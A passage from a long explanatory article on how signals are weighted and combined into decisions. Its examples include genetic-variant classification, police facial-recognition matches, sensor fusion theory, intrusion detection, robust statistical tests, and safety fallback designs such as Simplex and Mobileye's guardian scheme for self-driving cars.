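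The committee behind the rules relied on clinical consensus and gave the grades no numerical values. In 2018 the geneticist Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the list nevertheless fits Bayes' theorem well, according to *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*. Their version gives very strong evidence a likelihood ratio of 350. Each lower grade gets the square root of the ratio above it, which gives 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting. A later version replaces the ratios with points, so laboratories can add instead of multiplying.

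| Grade | Likelihood ratio | Points | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 | 2.93 |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 | 5.86 |

The 2015 rule therefore capped predictions at one point, or 0.73 on the evidence-score scale. A variant needs six points to be classified as likely pathogenic and ten for pathogenic.

*Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* gives a real case in which one point mattered. CYP1B1 is a gene linked to childhood glaucoma, and the variant p.Arg117Pro changes the amino acid at position 117 of its protein. The calculation below starts from the method's usual assumption of a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that the variant causes disease.

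| Evidence | Grade | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Found in a patient with a disease-causing variant on the other copy of the gene | Moderate | 4.33 | 0.48 | 32% |
| A different change at the same position causes disease | Moderate | 4.33 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Absent or very rare in the general population | Supporting | 2.08 | 4.3 | 81% |
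| Software predicts damage | Supporting | 2.08 | 9.0 | 90% |

The total is six points, just enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, the variant would have stayed in the "uncertain" class, with a probability of 81%. The prediction alone would have raised the probability only from 10% to 19%.

Other evidence can also outweigh a prediction. For another variant in the same gene, p.Tyr81Asn, a software prediction of harm counted as moderate evidence, worth two points. But the variant is more common in the population than a cause of the disease should be, which subtracts four points. The total of minus two classifies it as likely benign.

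Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items of evidence are independent, but prediction programs often are not independent of one another. *OtoVCE*, which describes a system for classifying hearing-loss variants, points out that capping computational evidence limits the error this can cause.

### Raising the cap by measurement

The one point given to a prediction was a cautious guess at its strength as evidence. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, measured that strength for missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Using variants whose effects experts had already established, they found the share that cause disease among variants with scores similar to each score a program can give, and converted that share to a likelihood ratio. If 10% of all variants cause disease,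 a score counts as supporting evidence when about 19% of variants with similar scores cause disease, moderate evidence at 32% and strong evidence at 68%.

Some programs' scores qualified as strong evidence that a variant is harmful, and some qualified as very strong evidence that a variant is harmless. A high enough score could now add four points instead of one. A variant needs six points to be classified as likely pathogenic, so even a strong prediction remained a corroborating signal, though it needed much less support from other evidence.

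Some geneticists worried that programs would now produce too many strong results. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* tested this on the genomes of 300 people in rare-disease research. The median person had one rare variant with a strong prediction of harm, and nobody had more than four. These counts ease the worry about volume but do not show that the strong predictions were correct.

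The 2022 thresholds apply to all genes, but a program may be more reliable for some genes than for others. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* sets separate thresholds for individual genes and uses them to reclassify variants, leaving all other evidence unchanged.

A fourth version of the rules, still a draft, would replace the list of combinations with points and guide laboratories through decision trees. ClinGen, the expert consortium helping to write it, was still changing the trial calculator in July 2026. That month it added a cap on evidence about splicing, the step in which cells cut and join RNA, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026).

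The draft standards may change the role of predictions again. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked specialist laboratories to classify 30 variants using the draft. One missense variant scored eight points, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic. They describe its evidence as "predict data only" but do not define the phrase, which may cover more than software. If it means software alone, a prediction would be enough on its own to classify a variant as likely pathogenic.

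### How closely laboratories follow the rules

The same pilot suggests that laboratories can apply a written scheme consistently when they have the same evidence. For 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain. But the people classifying the variants were experts taking part in a test, and they used a tool built for the purpose.

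In practice, people sometimes misapply the rules. Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, collected examples under the heading that the system "is not a 'wishlist'". In one, somebody had classed a variant as likely pathogenic on evidence worth at most two points. In another, somebody had counted the same evidence twice under different codes.

Researchers also apply different versions of the rule on predictions. *Interpreting rare missense variants in ABCB4 using ACMG recommended in silico tools* still treats agreement among all the programs as essential, as the 2015 rule did. *Likely Pathogenic/Pathogenic Variants in the Spliceosome Complex Genes* gives predictions moderate weight whenever several programs agree. Neither version of the rule supports that. The 2015 rule gave agreement one point, and the 2022 thresholds award more for a high score from a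 calibrated program, not for agreement among programs. The same prediction can therefore count for one point in one study and two in another.

These errors are at least easy to find when a report lists its evidence codes, because another geneticist can redo the sum. A detective's reasons for an arrest are harder to check if the warrant application omits the match or the evidence against it.

### Why police have no comparable measurement

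Geneticists could revise their rule because they had thousands of variants with known effects. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, which applies the same calibration method to newer programs, tested classification on 3,394 disease-causing and 3,605 harmless variants. Police rules came mostly from legal judgement and lawsuits over mistakes. Detroit's police department must report every week how many searches it ran and how many leads they produced, but it does not have to report how many leads named the wrong person.

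A police force that wanted to measure this would need more than one number, because the value of a match depends on the quality of the picture, the size of the database and the chance that the culprit is in it. It may also differ between groups, since Black people are at greater risk of misidentification, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). One average figure could be badly wrong for some suspects, just as one threshold for all genes can be wrong for some.

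Until those figures are available, the harm of a wrongful arrest is enough reason to strictly limit how police use a match. Even good figures would not settle the question, because probable cause is a legal standard. A court or legislature could decide that looking like a suspect should never be enough for an arrest, however accurate the software becomes.

The known outcomes in policing are also less trustworthy than those in genetics. Geneticists have some difficulty too, since laboratories may have used predictions to classify the variants that researchers later use to test the programs. But in policing, people charged on the basis of a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, according to what Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told reporters. If an innocent person does so, the police file will record a false match as correct.

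## The case for learning the weights from data

Geneticists raised the limit on how much weight software predictions could carry after measuring how often the predictions were right. Supporters of learned fusion would use data to set the weight of every signal. They argue that roles chosen by judgement discard information, because a reading usually holds more than a yes or a no, and because a signal's reliability varies with circumstances and past cases can show how. Some hospitals use early-warning scores fitted to patient records for these reasons, and researchers train models to check heart-rhythm alarms.

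For any limit on false alarms, there is a best possible rule for combining the outputs, and designers can calculate it if they know how often each combination occurs in real events and in non-events.

### Spending a budget of false alarms

*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) shows that, for a given limit on the false-alarm rate, the rule that detects the most events acts on the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios. These are also the outputs with the highest evidence scores.

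Acting on a combination of outputs catches some real events and raises some false alarms. To catch the most real events within a fixed limit on false alarms, the system should act first on the combinations with the fewest false alarms per real event, and stop when it reaches the limit. The table applies this rule to signals A, B and C from the earlier example, per million cases.

| Signals that fire | Real events | Non-events | False alarms per event detected | Rule that acts on this row and all rows above |
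|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 384 | 0.4 | 0.001 | All three |
| A and B only, or A and C only | 192 | 39 | 0.2 | A with at least one other |
| B and C only | 256 | 399 | 1.6 | Any two |
| A only | 24 | 959 | 40 | A alone, or B and C together |
| B only, or C only | 128 | 39,122 | 306 | Any one |
| None | 16 | 958,480 | 60,000 | Always act |

With a limit of 1,398 false alarms, the system can act on the cases in the first four rows, which is the rule "A alone, or B and C together". This rule detects 856 events, and no other rule detects more for the same number of false alarms. If the limit falls partway through a row, the best rule acts on a random share of the cases in that row.

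### The Chair–Varshney rule

Designers of sensor networks face this problem when each detector sends only a yes or a no. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best way to combine such reports from a given set of detectors. For detectors with detection rates dᵢ and false-alarm rates fᵢ, the total is

total = Σ ln(dᵢ / fᵢ) over the signals that fire + Σ ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) over the silent ones

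and the system acts if the total reaches a threshold. These are the evidence scores used above to explain caps.

The best threshold depends on how common events are and how bad each kind of error is. If a missed event is *c* times as bad as a false alarm and a share *p* of cases are real, the best threshold is ln((1 − p) / (cp)). In the example, one case in 1,000 is real, so if both errors are equally bad, the threshold is ln 999, or 6.91. The system should then act only when A fires with at least one other signal. It misses 424 events and raises 40 false alarms, the fewest total errors possible with these signals.

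The threshold falls as missed events become more serious. "A alone, or B and C together" is the best rule for any threshold above 1.18 and up to 3.22, which is the range where missing an event is between 40 and 306 times as bad as a false alarm. In that range, designers who chose those roles by judgement would have done as well as if they had fitted a model.

### Roles as weighted sums

The Chair–Varshney rule is also a weighted sum of yes-or-no outputs. A signal's weight is its score when it fires minus its score when it is silent, which is 7.31 for A and 5.28 for B and for C. To meet an evidence threshold of 3, the weights of the firing signals must add up to at least 7.09, which again gives "A alone, or B and C together".

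The maternity chart's weights (2 for A and 1 each for B and C, with a threshold of 2) produce exactly the same decisions. Three yes-or-no signals have only eight possible combinations, and a rule only sorts those eight into "act" and "don't act". Precise weights therefore matter only if they change the decision for at least one combination.

Badly assigned roles can still be worse than any threshold. Suppose the designers confused A with B and acted on "B alone, or A and C together". The system would act when only B fired, where there are 306 false alarms per event, but not when only A fired, where there are 40. It would detect 896 events and raise about 20,000 false alarms per million cases. No threshold on the evidence scores can produce that rule, so some other rule detects more events with the same number of false alarms, though it might have to act on a random share of the cases in a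 row.

Some sensible-looking roles can't be expressed as a weighted sum. One example is a rule for four signals that is satisfied by A and B together, or by C and D together, but not by A with C or B with D. The first two pairs require the four weights to add up to at least twice the threshold, and the last two require them to add up to less. If the signals are independent, such a rule is never the best one. It may be right if A and C tend to fail together and so do B and D.

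### What the yes-or-no version leaves out

Abdelkader and colleagues state that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal when the detectors' yes-or-no decisions are fixed, their error rates are known, and the decisions are independent of one another both when an event occurs and when it doesn't. Even then, the rule is optimal only among those that combine the decisions without using the measurements behind them. Learned fusion has more room to improve on the rule when any of these conditions fails.

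Suppose B's alarms can be strong or weak. Strong readings occur in 50% of real events and 0.1% of non-events, and weak ones in 30% and 1.9%, so B's overall rates are still 80% and 2%. A strong reading has a score of 6.21 and a weak one 2.76. If A and C are silent, a strong reading from B brings the total to 3.71, which is enough to act, and a weak one brings it to 0.25. In the yes-or-no version, both readings give a total of 1.18 and would not lead to action. If C behaves in the same way as B, acting on a lone strong reading from either signal detects 80 more events per million cases and adds 1,956 false alarms. That is about 24 false alarms for each additional event detected, fewer than the 40 that the designers already accept for A alone.

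Fixed roles can recover some of this by using more bands, as the red and yellow zones do. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) let sensors add one or more bits about the quality of each decision, and found performance comparable to a central test with all the data. A few bands per signal may therefore be enough if someone sets the boundaries well.

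Dependence between signals is harder to handle by judgement. Suppose that B and C always give the same false alarms, because both misread the same kind of harmless case. They then fire together on 2% of non-events, instead of the 0.04% expected if they were independent. The evidence score for B and C firing without A falls from 6.46 to 2.55, below the threshold of 3, so the pair should no longer trigger the action. A model that gives the pair its own weight can learn this from past cases even if nobody suspected a common cause.

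*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to correlated signals by adding correlations of every order, from pairs and triples up to the full set. When all the correlations are zero, the formula reduces to the original rule. But the number of correlations grows quickly, from four for three signals to 1,013 for ten, and each has one value for events and another for non-events. Few designers could guess those values, and most datasets contain too few real events to estimate them.

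A source's reliability can also depend on the kind of case. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups past cases by similar features and gives each source a separate weight in each group. When the combined answer to a past case was wrong, the method credits the source that opposed the error and penalises those that supported it. On 16 benchmark datasets, removing these weights lowered AUC, a standard measure of how well a system ranks cases, by 5.03%, more than removing any other component. The sources were decision trees, a simple type of classifier, so the gain could differ for physical sensors.

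### Hand-set and learned rules on simulated intrusions

Canale (2026) makes a direct comparison in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a study of detecting intruders in a large computer network. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation produces about 415,000 logged events a day from 35 sources. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real incident.

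Detectors turn these events into signals about a person, device or service, and a second stage combines the signals. Canale's best hand-set combination starts from a signal's score *s*, between 0 and 1, and discounts it by the number of times a day, *f*, that its rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

Each new signal with weight *w* raises the running risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), and the risk halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two different signals contributed or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

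These are roles assigned by a formula. A signal with a score of 0.9 from a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82 and can raise an alert on its own. If the rule fires 30 times a day, the weight is 0.23, and it takes about five such signals in quick succession to raise an alert. The formula uses data on how often each signal fires, but it needs no examples of attacks.

Canale compared it with two combinations fitted to labelled attacks in three simulated periods, and tested all three methods on seven other periods. The first was a likelihood ratio that treats the signals as independent, much like the Chair–Varshney rule with estimated rates. The second was a stacker, a model trained on the outputs of the other detectors.

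| Combination | Detection rate | Detection rate within ten false alarms a day | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, discounted by frequency | 55% | 45% | 0.86 |
| Learned likelihood ratio | 42% | 37% | 0.80 |
| Learned stacker | 70% | 59% | 0.77 |

The hand-set rule had the best average precision, which is the positive predictive value averaged over the possible thresholds. The stacker detected more attacks, both overall and within ten false alarms a day. The comparison at ten false alarms a day is fairer, because Canale does not report how many false alarms came with the stacker's overall detection rate of 70%. For a security team that can investigate only a few alerts a day, the stacker's 14-point lead is a substantial argument for learning the weights.

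The likelihood ratio did worse than the hand-set rule on every measure, although its formula is optimal when the signals are independent and their rates are known. Dependence between the signals is a likely reason. In another test, Canale counted agreement only between different detectors, not between rules of the same detector. False alarms fell from 290 to 78 a day, while the detection rate fell only from 62% to 58%, so much of the earlier agreement had come from rules of the same detector.

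Which hand-set rule was used also mattered more than whether the rule was hand-set or learned. On ten simulated periods, adding the scores detected 61% of attacks with 399 false alarms a day, while the frequency-discounted rule detected 62% with 30 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the simple sum detected 2% of attacks and the discounted rule detected 49%.

Two features of the test favour learning. The same simulator generated the training and test periods, so the stacker was never tested on a company that worked differently. The simulated company also suffers about 35 attacks a day, which gives the stacker far more labelled examples than a real company of 200 people could collect. All the figures for ten false alarms a day use thresholds chosen with hindsight. When Canale set thresholds in advance on separate periods, the discounted rule's detection rate fell from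 48% to 44%, and its false alarms exceeded ten a day in two of seven periods. Canale reports no such test for the stacker.

### New attacks and changed conditions

Canale tested a common objection to learned fusion, that it learns the attacks in its training data and misses new ones. Ten of the 26 attack types were written after the others for this test. Trained on only the first 16, the stacker scored 0.59 on a measure Canale does not name. Canale concludes that the stacker generalises to new types better than the rules it combines.

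The hand-set systems did badly. Canale had adjusted some of them on the first 16 types by adding exceptions for rules that kept firing on harmless activity, as security teams do. The adjusted frequency-discounted rule detected 90% of attacks of those types but only 22% of the new ones. Detection by adjusted rules without fusion fell from 85% to 22%. People who tune rules on known cases can overfit them too, so a role isn't safer just because a person wrote it. Some new attacks escaped because no detector measured what they changed, which neither roles nor weights can fix.

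Harmless changes can also defeat a hand-set formula. The discounted rule detected 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program when employees installed no other new software, but only 5% when they installed 300 new harmless programs a day. "Never seen before" became a common signal, and the formula discounted it almost to nothing.

When conditions change, learned models fail in a way that is easier to overlook. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of real files, with a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although the model still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the rise to 0.62% would reduce the share of flagged files that were actually malicious from about 50% to about 14%. Abdelkader and colleagues similarly warn that a small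 training error in a sensor network does not establish the false-alarm rate with new sensors or a new communication channel.

Supporters of learning reply that a model can be retrained. With monthly retraining, the classifier's false-alarm rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month reported except one, when it was 0.34%. Retraining is a good answer where reliable labels keep arriving, as they do for malware, but it doesn't help a missile-warning system, which has no steady supply of them.

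### Too few real events

Learned fusion is weakest where real events are rare, because the detection rates must be estimated from those events. If the designers of the A, B and C system don't know the signals' rates, they might have records of only ten real events to estimate them from. B detects 80% of events, so there is an 11% chance that it fired in all ten. If it did, its estimated miss rate is zero, and the score for its silence is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. This makes B an absolute veto, which the designers didn't intend. There is a 20% chance that this happens to B, C or both.

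The usual remedy is to pull extreme estimates towards the middle, for example by adding one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss. B's estimated detection rate becomes 11 out of 12, and its silence scores −2.46 instead of −1.59. If the other estimates are exactly right, the total when A fires alone still falls from 3.22 to 2.34, so A can no longer be a sole trigger because of luck in ten cases.

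Designers can rely less on real events by estimating false-alarm rates from non-events, which are plentiful, and detection rates from tests, as with the missile satellites. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that needs no labels. It counts how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of the others, and sorts those combined decisions into reliable and unreliable ones. If most of the detectors share an error, the method will underrate the one that is right.

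### Relying on one input

A fitted model can also put too much weight on a signal that happened to separate the training cases. Canale trained a classifier to recognise malware for Apple computers from file headers. In the training period, 65% of the malicious files were "universal" programs, which contain versions for two types of processor, and none of the harmless files were. The model scored an AUC of 0.999 on held-out files from that period. In the newest two weeks, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. A designer choosing which signals could flag malware on their own would probably not have included the universal format.

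Training can produce the same over-reliance when a neural network combines different kinds of input, such as video and sound, even if both are useful. The network learns from its remaining error. If it starts by giving a real event a probability of 50%, the error is 0.5. Once the easier input has raised that probability to 98%, the error is 0.02, so the training signal for the harder input is only one twenty-fifth as strong. Simple logistic regression still reaches the right weights if it is trained for long enough. A deep network may never learn to interpret the harder input, and then has little usable information when the easier one fails.

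Researchers call this modality imbalance. Remedies include slowing down learning from the dominant input, training each part of the network separately first, and hiding inputs at random during training so that the network learns to work without them. Accuracy can be high with all the inputs present even if the imbalance remains, so designers can check a remedy by removing each input in turn and measuring the detection rate again.

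### Equal weights

An older objection is that fitting weights often improves forecasts very little. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up sensible predictors with equal weights often forecasts new cases about as well as fitted weights, and usually better than experts' overall judgement. His examples included predicting students' grades and making psychiatric diagnoses. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them, so they lose some of their advantage on new cases.

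The A, B and C example shows that weighting signals equally can do little harm even when their reliability differs. Abdelkader and colleagues note that counting votes is equivalent to the Chair–Varshney rule only when the signals are equally reliable, and A's reliability is quite different from that of B and C. Yet "any two", which gives all three equal weights, is the best possible rule whenever a missed event is between 1.6 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Fitted weights improve on it only outside that range.

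Dawes's result depends on first choosing relevant predictors and putting them on a common scale. Canale's simple sum weighted the scores equally without adjusting for how much more often some rules fire than others, and it detected only 2% of attacks within ten false alarms a day. Discounting each signal by how often it fires produced most of the improvement, and the stacker later added to it. The discount required one count per signal and no labelled attacks.

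## The case for learned scores within fixed limits

Designers can let data set each signal's weight and still fix limits in advance that apply whatever the weight. Past cases can show how much weight an ordinary reading deserves, but they are a poor guide to failures that have never happened, so designers set limits to reduce the damage from such failures. A limit may apply to the evidence, such as a cap on how much one signal can count, or to the action, such as switching from a learned controller to a simpler one.

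### Huber's limit on each reading

When a system multiplies likelihood ratios, one absurd reading can outweigh all the others. Suppose 20 readings each have a ratio of one half. Together they give odds of about a million to one against a real event. If a faulty instrument then adds a reading with a ratio of 10 million, the combined evidence favours the event by almost 10 to 1.

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed limiting each ratio before multiplying. A ratio r becomes

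max(c′, min(c″, r))

so it can be no lower than c′ and no higher than c″. With an upper limit of 100, the faulty reading above still leaves the evidence more than 10,000 to one against the event.

Suppose a small share ε of the readings may follow any pattern, while the rest follow the designers' model. Huber proved that, with suitable limits, this test then has the lowest worst-case error of any test. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds for any number of readings, but that for some other descriptions of the uncertainty it holds only as the number grows large.

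The assumed share of corrupt readings determines the limits. Signal A in the earlier example fires on 60% of real events and 0.1% of non-events. If 1% of its readings may be corrupt, then in the worst case every corrupt reading is a false alarm or a missed event. A then fires on 0.99 × 0.6 = 59.4% of real events and on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 1.099% of non-events. Its alarm is worth ln(0.594 / 0.01099) = 3.99, instead of 6.40.

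The same 1% corruption lowers the value of B's alarm only from 3.69 to 3.28. A's alarm loses more value because the corruption could make its false alarms 11 times as common. By this calculation, capping A at 5 amounts to assuming that about 0.3% of its readings may be corrupt. With an action threshold of 3, A can no longer trigger action alone once the designers allow for one corrupt reading in about 4,000.

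The guarantee covers a share of readings across many cases. An attacker who corrupts A only in the few cases that matter may alter well under 1% of its readings overall and still make A wrong in every one of those cases. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends Huber's test to cases where designers can give only a range of possible models for events and non-events. The extended test controls the false-alarm rate even if the analyst decides when to stop collecting data after seeing some of it.

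Huber also thought readings that disagree with the rest might be a prime source of information for improving the model. A system that limits a reading's effect on the decision can still send that reading to someone for a closer look.

### Monotonic constraints

A cap limits how much a signal can contribute, but a learned model can also get the direction of the signal's effect wrong. In the 1990s, researchers training models on the records of pneumonia patients found that one had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care.

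With a monotonic constraint, designers specify that the risk score may never fall as a particular reading gets worse, and the fitting procedure finds the best model that meets this condition. In logistic regression, the reading's weight can't be negative. In models built from decision trees, the training software rejects any split that would give a worse reading a lower score.

The constraint is especially useful when real events are rare. Suppose a signal fires on 10% of real events and 2% of non-events, and the designers have records of ten real events. The chance that the signal fired in none of them is 35%. In that case, an unconstrained model would learn that an alarm from this signal is evidence against an event. A constrained model would, at worst, give the signal no weight.

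However, designers need to know which direction is worse. Blood pressure can be dangerously high or dangerously low, so they would have to split it into two signals. Fixing the direction can also rule out a real effect. If passing lorries set off both a vibration sensor and a motion detector, vibration is a good reason to discount the motion detector's alarm. A model that is only allowed to treat vibration as a sign of a burglar can't learn that.

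### Hard overrides

A monotonic constraint still lets the model give a signal almost no weight. If the designers want a signal to trigger the action regardless of the learned score, they can add a hard override, so that the system acts when either the score reaches its threshold or that signal fires.

In the example, an override for A guarantees that the system detects at least 60% of real events, even if the learned model permanently stops responding. But A also raises 999 false alarms per million cases, and retraining the model can't remove them. Each further override adds its own false alarms, so a system with many overrides behaves much like the "any one" rule.

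### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way for a simple controller to take over from a complex one. This Simplex architecture combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008, a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

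In a simple example, a fast, complicated program sorts a list and a checker examines the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The fast program can contain any number of bugs without the system returning a wrong list.

A moving machine is harder to protect, because it can't discard a bad action and start again. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes one method, a planner that chooses each move so that a fallback can always bring the machine to a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't need to match the learned one's abilities. In a car, it might only be able to stop.

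Simulations suggest that such a backup can prevent many crashes. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a rule-based layer that could replace a learned planner's path for a self-driving car reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the experimenters hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned system. The car hit it in every run without a separate safety layer, but braked in both designs that had one. This shows that the backup works when the learned system misses an obstacle, but because the experimenters caused the failure, it doesn't show how often that happens.

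*Certified Control* argues that the classic safety monitor is insufficient for self-driving cars, partly because the monitor has to determine whether the road is clear. A simple monitor may get this wrong, and one that detects obstacles as well as the main system does is probably too complex to verify. *The Safety Shell* (2023) adds that designs with one monitor and one fallback are sensitive to false alarms from the monitor, and that the fallback has limited capabilities once it takes over.

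### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes dividing the work among three subsystems in its account of a 2024 talk by its executives. The *primary* proposes an output, such as a path for the car or the position of its lane. The *fallback* proposes its own. The *guardian* only judges whether the primary's output is valid. The car uses the primary's output if the guardian judges it valid, and otherwise uses the fallback's, which the guardian doesn't check.

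| Primary's output | Guardian's verdict | Output used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Valid | Primary's | Good |
| Good | Invalid (wrong) | Fallback's | Good if the fallback is right |
| Bad | Invalid | Fallback's | Good if the fallback is right |
| Bad | Valid (wrong) | Primary's | Bad, even if the fallback is right |

The scheme produces a bad result if and only if at least two of its three subsystems fail. If each subsystem fails independently with probability ε, the scheme fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about three in a million when ε is one in 1,000.

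A majority vote among three subsystems has the same failure rate as the primary-guardian-fallback method, and for yes-or-no decisions the two are identical. Mobileye gives the example of a car deciding whether to brake, with the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them, so following it means following the majority. Braking whenever any sensor signals it would make unnecessary braking about three times as common, according to Mobileye's slides from the CES trade show.

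The methods differ when there are more than two possible answers. Three systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority. They might also draw the same lane in three slightly different places, all good enough to drive on. The guardian avoids this problem because it only accepts or rejects one proposal, and several different proposals could pass.

The CES slides show how the company assigns the roles for three tasks. In the table, RSS stands for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formulas for safe distances.

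| Task | Primary | Guardian | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on the road | Neural network that fuses all the subsystems | RSS check on each sensor separately, decided by two out of three | Minimal braking if two of the three sensors show a violation, otherwise an end-to-end network |
| Lanes | Neural network that fuses camera and map | Neural network that validates lanes | Path from an end-to-end network |
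| Traffic lights | System built from separate stages | "Stop or go" neural network | End-to-end network |

The arrangement for objects combines learned scores with fixed limits. A learned network weighs all the evidence, but the guardian vetoes any course that two of the three sensors show to be unsafe. One sensor alone can't trigger the veto, so each serves as a corroborating signal.

For lanes and traffic lights, the guardian is itself a learned network. That fixes which subsystem makes the final decision, but nobody can verify the guardian as they could a simple controller in Simplex. The slides also list only the camera and Mobileye's map as inputs for these tasks, so dirt on a lens might cause errors in all three subsystems at once. If each subsystem failed once in 1,000 occasions, and 1% of those failures had a cause that made all three fail together, the scheme would fail about 13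 times in a million instead of three.

### Why not train one network?

In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, argue against feeding every sensor into one network and letting training set the weights. In their example, the correct answer is +1 or −1, and two sensors report it directly, each with error rate ε. A third sensor is just as accurate, but the network can read it only by multiplying three inputs, which takes a long time to learn.

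If the designers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the sensors keeps an error rate of ε for a time proportional to T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the hard sensor alone. If ε is one in 1,000, that could be about 1,000 times T. The modality imbalance described in the previous section causes this delay.

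The theorem proves that joint training can fail in this way, but not that it does so with real cameras and radars. Mobileye still uses a learned fusion of all its subsystems as its primary system for objects, but it also trains the subsystems separately and uses them to check the result.

### Evidence on performance

The evidence for Mobileye's scheme is mostly its design and a proof that assumes independent failures. At CES in January 2025, Mobileye predicted that its next camera system would run for 500 to 1,000 hours between failures, compared with 5 to 10 for the previous one. But the new system also had ten times the computing power.

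Other carmakers use related designs. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 has a main channel that fuses data from all the sensors. It switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says this strongly resembles Mobileye's scheme. GM's *Compound AI* describes adding constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road to a system trained end to end.

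*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with designs that separate driving, checking and fallback. The researchers, from the University of Florence and the vehicle-software company TTTech Auto, modelled a motorway system whose complex parts each failed about once in 100,000 hours, with one failure in eight due to a shared cause. They did not include Mobileye's scheme.

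When three working systems disagreed no more than once in 100,000 hours, the voting design kept the car running longest. At one disagreement in 10,000 hours, it had the lowest safety and the shortest running time of all the designs, because the car kept making emergency stops, some of which failed. That supports Mobileye's objection to voting on outputs that can legitimately differ.

The safest design over the modelled 35,000 hours had a separate checker for the fallback, which Mobileye's scheme lacks, but it grew less safe with time because it let the car continue after some failures. Another design stopped the car at the first failure, which made it more consistently safe but less reliable. These results come from a mathematical model that leaves out repairs, and they have not been tested on real cars, so the ranking of the designs is more informative than the exact figures.

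### What the limits cost

A limit reduces accuracy whenever the limited signal is right. If the designers in the A, B and C example allow for 1% corruption, they miss the 24 events per million cases that only A detects. In return, they avoid 959 false alarms if A's readings are clean, and about 10,500 in the worst case. Designers who are confident in A would miss those events in exchange for protection they don't need.

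Cars with fallbacks have a similar drawback. In *SafetyNet*, the layer that cut collisions by 95% also increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. In a second experiment in *Synergistic Simplex*, the learned system finished fastest because it exceeded the speed the safety layer treated as safe.

Someone also has to choose the limits. Huber's test requires an assumed share of corrupt readings. *Fallback-Safe MPC* requires a bound on normal perception errors, and the tighter the designers make it, the more readily the fallback takes over. Mobileye wants regulators to define what counts as a reasonable risk. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would crawl in case a child ran out, blocking the traffic behind it. In its CES slides, Mobileye classes a baby lying on the road as an unreasonable risk to leave uncovered, and two simultaneous flat tyres as a reasonable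 one. Most risks fall between those examples, and accident statistics alone can't determine how much delay people should accept to avoid them.

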